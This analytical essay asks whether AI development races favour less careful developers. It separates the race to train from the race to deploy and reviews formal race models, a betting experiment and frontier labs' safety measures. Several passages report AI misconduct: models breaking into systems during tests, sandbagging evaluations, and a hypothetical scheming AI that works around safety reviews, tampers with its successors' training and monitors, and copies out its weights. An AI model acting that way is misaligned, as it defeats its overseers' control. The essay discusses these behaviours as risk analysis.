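# First to Train or First to Deploy: Which AI Race Favours the Least Careful Developer?

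## The argument and the two races it combines

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Their products are models, which are programs with billions of numerical settings called weights. A developer adjusts the weights by training the model on large amounts of text and then on tasks. More capable models are more useful but also more dangerous, because a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can also be used to break into the bank. In the extreme case, people misusing an AI system, or the system acting on its own, could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

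A common argument holds that competition favours the developer that takes the least care. It runs as follows:

1. Safety work costs time.
2. Developers differ in how much safety work they do.
3. The developer that does the least is therefore faster than equally able rivals, and reaches a dangerous capability first.
4. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability sets the risk for everyone.

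If all four premises are true, everyone's risk depends on the least careful serious competitor. Selection for carelessness is the tendency, described in premise 3, for developers to win a race because doing less safety work makes them faster.

There is direct evidence that safety work causes delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to research. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (RL) on its newest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned RL run on hold. (RL is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to its scores.) Monitoring alone used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Still, a delay to one model need not slow a whole company. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief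 scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that in the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed chips.

Developers do differ, at least in their written policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent AI model evaluator METR, compares twelve companies' policies and describes each as a distinct approach to risk. But competition could eliminate these differences. In the game that *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) analyses, all players settle on the same level of safety restrictions even when they weigh catastrophe differently.

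Whether the careless developer is also the fastest is harder to settle. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk, points to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and to Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after managers had played down a known flaw. Both companies are still very large, which is good evidence that a company can survive cutting corners but weaker evidence that doing so helps it win.

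Rinehart (2026) argues nearly the reverse in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*: pressure to release new models has rewarded better tools for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. This is partly right, because a model that ignores instructions sells badly. The essay *Don’t rely on a race to the top* observes that customers get upset when models prove unreliable. But the pressure comes largely from these customers, and they can complain only about models they can use.

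The pressure also depends on how close the race is. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, describes competitive pressure as the slope of the curve that relates a competitor's effort to its chance of winning. The slope is steep when rivals are close, and flat when one is so far ahead or behind that more effort wouldn't change its chances. A developer could easily be in both positions at once, a year ahead of its rivals in the models it has trained but level with them in the products it sells.

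Premise 4 assumes that the harm comes before anyone can respond to the leader. A later developer that takes even less care adds a danger of its own. Being first matters most where the first serious accident or misuse would be irreversible.

### Two meanings of "first"

The argument doesn't specify what a developer has to do to be first. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on competition between states, describes actors who rush to deploy a technology because a rival may otherwise deploy it first and reap the benefits. In a well-known 2016 race model, a team wins by building the AI first. These are different races. The race to train is the competition to be first to have a model with a given capability, whether or not it is released. The race to deploy is the competition to be first to make that capability available outside the company.

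The developer that wins the race to train can lose the race to deploy, as an invented example shows. A careful developer finishes training a model in March, spends six months on tests and misuse filters, and releases the model in September. A careless rival finishes training an equally capable model in June and releases it in July. The careful developer wins the race to train by three months, but the rival wins the race to deploy by two months because it skipped the tests. Skipping them didn't help the rival in the race to train, since the tests would have come after training. If the careful developer also spent four months isolating and pausing its training, it would finish in July and lose both races.

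The tests and filters are release-side safety work, which a developer does after training a model and which delays only its release. The isolating and pausing are training-side safety work, which delays the capability itself. Release-side work can make the race to deploy favour less careful developers, but only training-side work can make the race to train favour them much.

So the argument is valid only if premises 3 and 4 use "first" in the same sense. Someone who supports premise 3 with stories of rushed releases, and premise 4 with the dangers of an unreleased model, means "first to deploy" in one and "first to train" in the other. This shift is easy to miss in the Volkswagen and Boeing examples because cars and aircraft do nearly all their harm after they are sold, so the race to market is the one that matters.

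The two races affect each other. An early release brings in revenue that can pay for the next round of training, and release tests occupy staff and chips that could have been used for it. A developer that is careless at release may therefore train its next model somewhat sooner. This effect is indirect and its size is an empirical question, whereas a pause in training immediately delays a developer by the full length of the pause.

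### What can go wrong at each stage of a model's life

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Here it helps to split research into three stages and release into two.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text and picks up most of its general knowledge. It does not yet act on anything, so the main danger is that someone steals the weights. A company can end the risks of using a model by taking it off the market or stopping its staff from using it, but a trained model stays worth stealing for as long as it exists, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out.

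In an RL run, the model starts to write and run code and use software tools, and it may learn to cheat to earn a high score. It has not yet finished its safety training, and it takes vast numbers of actions that no person checks one by one. OpenAI gives both facts as reasons for strict controls on research, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Researchers may also run a model on a larger scale than the public version allows. For example, OpenAI put 10,000 agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

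During evaluation, the developer measures what the model can do. Testers may weaken the safeguards to see the full extent of a dangerous skill. OpenAI did this in cybersecurity tests in July 2026, during which its models broke into another company's systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Tests can also miss a danger. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that a model might do badly on purpose to avoid tighter restrictions. When tests work, they can reveal a danger well before release. In August 2026, while Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, stating that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in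 many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Then the company's own staff and systems begin to use the model. 日本時事新聞 reports that internal use at OpenAI gives a model access to the internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure. Safeguards can be weaker at this stage than after public release. Companies experiment with "helpful-only" versions that refuse no request, and Stix and colleagues expect companies to have less incentive to invest in safety when there are no outside customers. The stage can last months, as it did with GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before the public did. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model built for long tasks whose monitored internal use revealed problems that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and later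 restored part of it.

A limited release gives chosen outsiders access to the model. OpenAI, for example, offers stronger capabilities to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. The remaining danger is that a vetted user has bad intentions, or that a criminal takes over a vetted user's account.

Public release gives everyone else access to the model, including people who want to do harm and competitors who copy its abilities by training on its answers. A developer can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

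### Which date each safety measure delays

A delay early in this sequence pushes back every later date unless the developer makes up the time, while work done late does not affect the earlier dates. Safety measures can therefore be sorted by when they occur in the sequence. Some of the measures in the table are OpenAI's current practice and others are proposals. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. METR wants companies to secure their weights before they develop stronger models, and Stix and colleagues want tiered staff access.

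| Safety measure | Delays training? | Delays internal use? | Delays release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing an RL run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Isolating training from the internet | Yes, while engineers rebuild the systems | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring RL runs | Yes, by using computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Safety documentation before an RL run continues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Securing weights before training a stronger model | Yes, for the stronger model | Yes | Yes |
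| Testing alignment before staff use the model | No | Yes | Usually |
| Limiting which staff may use the model | No | Yes, for the staff it excludes | No |
| Testing by outside experts before release | No | No | Yes |
| Misuse filters for the public version | No | Only if the staff version needs them too | Yes |
| Releasing to vetted users first | No | No | Yes, for everyone else |
| Outside assessors who work inside the company | No | No | No |

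The last row describes a pilot that OpenAI announced in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. Their work runs in parallel with the company's own, so it causes no delay unless they find something that makes the company stop. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes tools that can also run in parallel, to catch AI agents that misuse a company's computing power, for instance by starting training runs without permission. Such safety work costs money, but a rival gains little or no time by skipping it.

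Where a measure falls in the table is partly the developer's choice. OpenAI installs its filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons before internal use, in the same form as for the public, so at OpenAI they delay both dates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires earlier safety work for more dangerous models. A model rated "High" for capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" needs them during development too, whatever the release plans. Such a rule slows a company in the race to deploy while its models are moderately dangerous, and in both races once they are very dangerous. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

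### Danger before release

METR's January 2025 essay makes the clearest short case for caring about the earlier dates. METR argues that testing a product before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medicines because the buyer bears most of the risk. A powerful AI model, however, can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, in three ways. Thieves can steal the weights. Employees can misuse the model, and a few people may end up deciding in secret how to use a very powerful system. The model can also pursue goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or win over human supporters, and some of this could happen during training. A test just before release comes too late to prevent misuse by employees or the pursuit of unintended goals, and testing at any time does little to prevent theft.

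METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments require security long before anyone deploys a product. It still considers pre-release testing probably necessary, because it prevents many harms by outside users. It also asks companies to test earlier, before wide internal use at the latest, to forecast what their next model will be able to do, to improve security and internal monitoring, and to disclose how they handle unreleased models. In early 2025 this case rested on reasoning and analogy. The break-in during OpenAI's tests has since provided a real example of a model acting outside its limits before release, though on a scale far below catastrophe.

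The premises of the argument about carelessness do not account for theft. A careful developer with weak security can win the race to train and then have its model stolen by someone who takes no care at all.

Apollo Research's report, published three months later, focuses on internal use and sets out two scenarios. In one, people lose control because a company uses AI to automate its own AI research. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance to a third each year. They then suppose that an internal AI system raises this yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. Since nine is three squared, the company makes a year's progress in six months. They call this a tripling of the rate, but in calendar terms it is a doubling; research at three times the speed would give a 27-fold yearly gain. In the scenario, each new system then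 helps to build the next, and staff have less and less time to check any of them.

The danger grows if one of these systems is scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Such a system does good work at first, so the company gives it more computing power and freedom. Safety reviews and human objections slow it down, so it learns to work around them, and each success reinforces the habit. Eventually it may be able to tamper with the training of its successors or the tools that monitor it. By the time anyone notices, taking back control could be very hard.

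In the other scenario, the AI does what its users want, and they use it to take power. A company, or a small group of its leaders, gains an enormous advantage from rapid internal progress. If the progress comes from better software, there are no new data centres to alert outsiders. The group could then use its systems for persuasion, cyberattacks or military planning, and either displace democratic institutions gradually or attempt a coup that would once have needed many human conspirators.

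Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the report acknowledges how little anyone outside the companies knows about internal use. But neither scenario requires a company to release a model. Stix and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hold back their best models, since a model that speeds up research may be worth more as a secret than as a product. In that case, companies would keep racing to train models even when they had much less reason to race to deploy them, and outside tests and public misuse filters would do little to reduce the main danger.

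### Four questions for any case

Which race was at work in a given episode, and whether it favoured carelessness, depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Which date did the safety work delay?** Work that held up only the release cannot explain who trained the model first.
2. **Who trained first, and who released first?** Companies publish release dates and often keep training dates to themselves, so the first half of the answer may be a rough estimate.
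3. **At what stage did danger appear?** A capability that is dangerous as soon as it exists makes the race to train the important one, while a danger that needs millions of users belongs to the race to deploy.
4. **Did the developer's care make a difference?** A careless company may lead because it has more chips or better researchers, and a careful one may suffer the same accident as its rivals.

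## A race model with one finishing line, and with two

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013; *AI & Society* 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. The model has only one finishing line, so a team cannot be first to train its AI but second to release it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.

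The winner's safety level, s, then determines the outcome for everyone. The winner's AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose one team has a capability of 1.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.7, while its rival has a capability of 1.0 and chooses 0.4. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.6, so the less capable team wins because it took less care. Its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 30% for the AI that the more capable team would have built.

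The model has two more quantities. The first, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives an example in which enmity of 0.4 means that a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. The second, µ, is the highest capability a team can have. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes the winner. When µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and the only stable outcome is that no team takes precautions.

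### How much safety the teams choose

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

With nothing to tell them apart, all n teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra bit of winning chance is worth the difference, which is se. The team therefore gains εse/µ. Against this, it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The team keeps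 cutting until gain and cost are equal:

s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety. More rivals and more enmity make the race more dangerous because both are in the denominator of the formula.

When each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability between it and the second-best team, divided by the enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. The second team can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than this gap. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team would have to go below 0.2 to win, and victory would then be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win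 is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the second team has no reason to undercut the leader. It would have a reason if the leader's safety level were any higher than 0.4.

The table applies the three sets of formulas to a race in which µ is 2.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
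| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes these races more dangerous, a result Armstrong and colleagues present as surprising. A team that knows it is weak gambles, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But when both µ and enmity are low, the race in which everyone knows everything can be safer than the one in which teams know only their own capability. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 10 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

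The ablest team wins in each of this model's equilibria, so the model does not quite support the idea that races favour the careless, though people often cite it for that. The result holds whether teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In the first case all teams take equal care, and in the second the ablest team is also the most careful. Competition makes teams less careful than they would otherwise be, but no team overtakes an abler one by being careless, because the teams all want the same things and differ only in ability. For a race to select for carelessness, teams must also differ in some other way, such as whether they believe in the danger. The weaker team in the opening example won because a difference of this kind, which the model leaves out, led it to choose less safety than its rival.

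### Why there is only one finishing line

In this model, a team wins the race, collects the profits and exposes the world to a possible disaster the moment it builds its AI. There is no stage at which an AI is finished but unreleased. Every unit of safety therefore lowers a team's score in the same single race, whether it represents isolating a training run or testing a finished product.

The model can describe either race. The variable s would stand for training-side safety work alone in the race to train, and would include release-side work as well in the race to deploy. Problems arise when a reader switches between these readings. Bova and colleagues open by stating that models of this competition show strong pressure on firms to deploy AI before it is safe, yet in the Armstrong model, which they use, the winner is the team that develops AI first. The difference between developing and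 deploying first does not affect the mathematics as long as there is only one finishing line.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax a different assumption, that the highest score wins for certain. In their version, two states compete to put a dangerous military technology into use, and luck helps decide the winner. A quantity they call decisiveness sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. By their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, a 73% chance when it is 10 and a 99% chance when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

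Luck also weakens the surprising result that a race can be more dangerous when states know each other's capabilities. States with this knowledge may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. They also drop the assumption that the winner alone sets the risk, which the fourth premise of the argument about carelessness also makes. The race then becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters, because each side relies partly on the other's precautions and invests less in its own.

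Two more recent models keep the single finishing line but change what happens before it. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, explains why players who fear catastrophe to different degrees end up with the same restrictions. Each player decides how far to restrict its technology, for instance how much an AI may do on its own. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past an unknown threshold it destroys everyone. The danger depends only on the least restricted version, so a player with tighter restrictions can loosen them to match and gain power without adding risk. Everyone does so, and the player who most wants to win determines how strict the shared level can be.

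The danger depends on how strongly an advantage in power affects who wins. In Polborn's numerical example, two players value victory at only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 7% if the contest responds moderately to power and 42% if it responds ten times as strongly. Here too the careless player gains no lasting advantage, since the others copy it. A single choice again sets both competitive strength and danger, so Polborn's model can't represent a company that puts strict filters on its public AI while its own staff use an unrestricted version.

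*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Safety lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

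The two models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Polborn's, a race is most dangerous with two players, provided that no player values victory more than it fears catastrophe. With many rivals, a small increase in power is unlikely to be enough to beat all of them, while dying is equally bad however many others die too. In the later model, which Polborn helped to write, more firms mean more danger. The results differ because restrictions in the first model require no money or staff, whereas safety in the second competes with speed for both. So there is no general answer to whether a race among five companies is safer than a race between two.

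All these models also treat the danger as the result of one choice about safety. In others, such as the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger builds up as the technology advances.

### An experiment on falling behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, weak teams gamble because it is mathematically their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people do when they play such a race for money. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, paired them at random and had each play a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

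In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units (£2), far more than anyone was likely to earn from the rounds, and tied players shared the prize.

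However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk that losers did not face. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of a setback. Both players could see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk throughout.

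Neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance came true. Players in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group, and both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time after the first round. A separate test of people's appetite for gambling also failed to predict how they would play. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, so the size of the risk had some effect.

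The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's behaviour. If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round but the opponent had chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of now choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high as if both had chosen Safe. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind in the race also raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

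The result about position deserves some caution. Fernández Domingos and Han found it in exploratory analysis after their main predictions had failed. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. The pattern also fades, and may reverse, after a player's own Unsafe move. In a simpler regression that ignores how position combines with earlier moves, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant at the usual level.

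In this experiment, the player who is behind has always been the more careful one so far, because both players make the same number of moves and the only way to gain ground is to choose Unsafe when the other player chooses Safe. A player who is one step behind has chosen Unsafe exactly two fewer times than the opponent. An outright winner must also have chosen Unsafe more often than the loser, so the design selects for carelessness. The experiment therefore cannot test whether races favour careless developers, but it gives some evidence on how a careful player reacts to losing ground.

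Fernández Domingos and Han list other limits. The game was short, and the danger fell on the player who caused it, whereas a catastrophe would harm everybody. Still, the finding about opponents is strong, and it fits Polborn's account, in which players copy the least restrained of their rivals. A simulated population using four simple strategies, two of which copied the opponent's last move, also reproduced the broad pattern across the three groups.

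Other work on races between states suggests that being behind makes a state careless only under some conditions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft model of races to deploy, finds that a laggard cuts corners when it is close enough to win by doing so and strongly dislikes losing to its rival. The paper compares the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and runners who are level have little need to cheat, but a runner slightly behind can win only by taking a short cut.

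If laggards really are the careless ones, the third premise of the argument gets cause and effect partly backwards. A developer may be careless because it is slow, and carelessness puts it in front only if the time saved exceeds the time it was behind. How much time a shortcut saves depends on the race. A company that is two months behind in training and saves two weeks by training carelessly is still behind. If it also skips three and a half months of release tests, it can easily reach the market first.

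### Two labs and two dates

The following example is an illustration that comes from none of the papers above, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates. Two equally able labs, one careful and one careless, each train a model with the same dangerous capability. If both took the same care, the gap between the dates they finished training would follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 months. Neither lab would then have an advantage on average, and they would finish within three months of each other in about two races out of three.

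The careless lab saves half a month in training, about as long as OpenAI's two-week pause in RL mentioned earlier. It saves another 3.5 months between training and release by skipping tests and filters.

1. **Training.** The careless lab trains first unless luck puts it more than half a month behind. Half a month is one sixth of a standard deviation, and the chance that a normal variable is no further below its mean than that is 0.57.
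2. **Release.** By the release date the careless lab has saved four months in total. It releases first unless luck puts it more than four months behind, which is 1.33 standard deviations. The probability is 0.91.
3. **Different winners.** The careful lab trains first but releases second whenever luck favours it by between half a month and four months. This happens with probability 0.34, the difference between 0.91 and 0.57.
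4. **More costly training.** Suppose care in training comes to cost 3 months instead of half a month. The careless lab then trains first unless luck puts it a full standard deviation behind, so its chance rises from 0.57 to 0.84. Its chance of releasing first rises to 0.98.

If the two labs were equally careful, each of these chances would be 0.5. Carelessness therefore adds 0.07 to a lab's chance of training first and 0.41 to its chance of releasing first. A model with a single finishing line does not show this difference, or that in a third of all races one lab trains first and the other releases first.

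These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the original example the same.

| Situation | Careless lab trains first | Careless lab releases first |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Care in training costs 3 months | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Luck is smaller (standard deviation 1 month) | 0.69 | More than 0.99 |
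| Luck is larger (standard deviation 6 months) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Careless lab starts 2 months behind | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| One careless lab against four careful ones | 0.26 | 0.76 |

The amount of luck has the same role here as decisiveness does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. When developers' dates are predictable, even a difference of half a month matters. The fifth row describes a careless laggard that will probably lose the race to train but win the race to deploy. In the last row, a lab with no advantage would come first with probability 0.2, so training carelessly adds only 0.06.

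Several things would invalidate the example, most obviously a difference in ability. A careful lab with enough extra chips to train three months faster would usually train first even if its care delayed it by half a month or a month.

Carelessness can also slow a lab down. Suppose careless training has a one-in-four chance of causing an accident that sets the lab back four months. The careless lab then saves half a month but loses one month on average to accidents, and its chance of training first falls to 0.46. Even a lab that cared only about speed would do better to be careful.

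The example treats the race as a single round, but real developers train one model after another. If revenue from an early release let the careless lab start its next model a month sooner, its chance of training that model first would rise from 0.57 to 0.69. Release dates also depend on chance events of their own, such as a shortage of chips for serving customers. If these added further random variation to the gap between release dates, with a standard deviation of 3 months, the careless lab's chance of releasing first would drop from 0.91 to 0.83.

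The most serious omission in this model is that the two labs never react to each other, although such reactions are the main subject of the formal models and the clearest finding of the experiment. A careful lab that saw its rival gaining would be tempted to cut some of its safety work. If training-side and release-side work reduced the danger equally, the lab would cut the training-side work first, because that work slows it in both races.

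## Models that separate the danger of training from the danger of use

A race model can distinguish training from use only if it gives each its own danger, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does. Gan's model follows competing labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the engineering work of AI research by itself and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period.

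### How Gan's model works

Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research trains stronger models, and safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. In the baseline, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Progress accelerates because compute doubles every six months and better models help with the research. By the end of the period, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. However, a lab needs four times the research compute to progress twice as fast.

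*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides the risk of catastrophe, meaning a loss of control over AI or a failure on that scale, into two hazards. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. State hazard is the danger of keeping an existing model in use. It rises with the model's capability and accumulates every month. Gan credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and notes that during a pause, step hazard stops but state hazard continues.

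Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers both hazards for every later model. The full formula is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here λ is the monthly rate of catastrophe, h(F) is the state hazard at the current capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the speed of progress, dF/dt, converts it to a monthly rate. The last factor is the protection from safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the baseline level adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts every later hazard to 36% of what it would have been. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

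An example with invented numbers shows why slower training doesn't automatically reduce the total hazard. Suppose a model carries a state hazard of 0.02 a month, and training its successor adds a step hazard of 0.03. If the training takes one month, the total is 0.05. If it takes three months, the total is 0.09, because the lab spends two more months exposed to the current model. If a year of safety research comes first, the three-month total falls from 0.09 to about 0.03, although that year adds some state hazard.

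In Gan's baseline, when labs race at full speed, slowing down by one month lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.11 through extra knowledge and raises it by less than 0.03 through longer exposure. If safety research produced no knowledge, labs would have no reason to slow down, even by agreement.

### Inputs and results

The baseline has three labs. Gan compares a race among them to a common rule that sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff.

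| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row consists of inputs. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan assumed the 50% share and adjusted the rewards for speed until racing labs would choose that share. Gan also assumed that step and state hazard contribute equally to the danger at full speed, and that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the rise in capability. Because progress accelerates, this second half takes only the last 3 of the 18 months.

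The other rows follow from these inputs, and none of the figures is an estimate of the real risk. If the race carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The equal split between the hazards matters less than the probability assumed for the race. The common rule leaves a probability of 4.6% if state hazard makes up a quarter of the danger at full speed, and 7.0% if it makes up three quarters. But the model can't reproduce the assumed race when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months.

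Labs race in this model because each bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, while finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it removes at least 0.083 of cumulative hazard. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, and most of the difference comes from the prize.

More safety research helps, but racing labs undo part of the benefit. If every lab must put 25% of its compute into safety research, the probability under the common rule falls to 4.1%. Racing labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, so the probability for them falls only to 53.6%. For the same reason, Gan expects the audits in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 not to slow the race.

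The probability of catastrophe also depends on how labs use a delay. In the table's last row, it is still 47% after a year's delay because safety research stays at 5% of compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a lab that first puts all its compute into safety research, then repeats the full-speed path at most a year late. Because its chips are newer, the lab can do the same research with a smaller share of its compute and put the rest into safety. Gan puts the probability of catastrophe for this lab at 8%, but customers would get essentially nothing for two years.

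### Where public release comes in

Gan's model describes a race to train, because it includes no release date and a lab improves its chance of the commercial prize by reaching the end of the takeoff period early. The hazard depends on how capable the lab's best AI model is, how fast capability is rising and how much safety knowledge has built up, but not on whether the AI model is public. Gan's explanation of state hazard mentions deployed models and doesn't discuss internal use separately. But since the formula has no release date, an AI model must count as "in use" as soon as the lab has it, even if only the lab's own staff can use it.

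Serving customers adds nothing to the danger either, even though they receive almost 95% of all compute under the common rule. Revenue from them does not enter the labs' final payoff. The model therefore leaves out dangers that grow with the number of users, such as widespread misuse, which belong to the race to deploy. It assumes that all the danger comes from each lab's strongest model, whether or not that model is released, so it cannot be used to judge which race is more dangerous.

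### Customers and research use the same chips

The race to train and the race to deploy compete for the same chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement, which describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company can direct to research, customers or internal use. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025.

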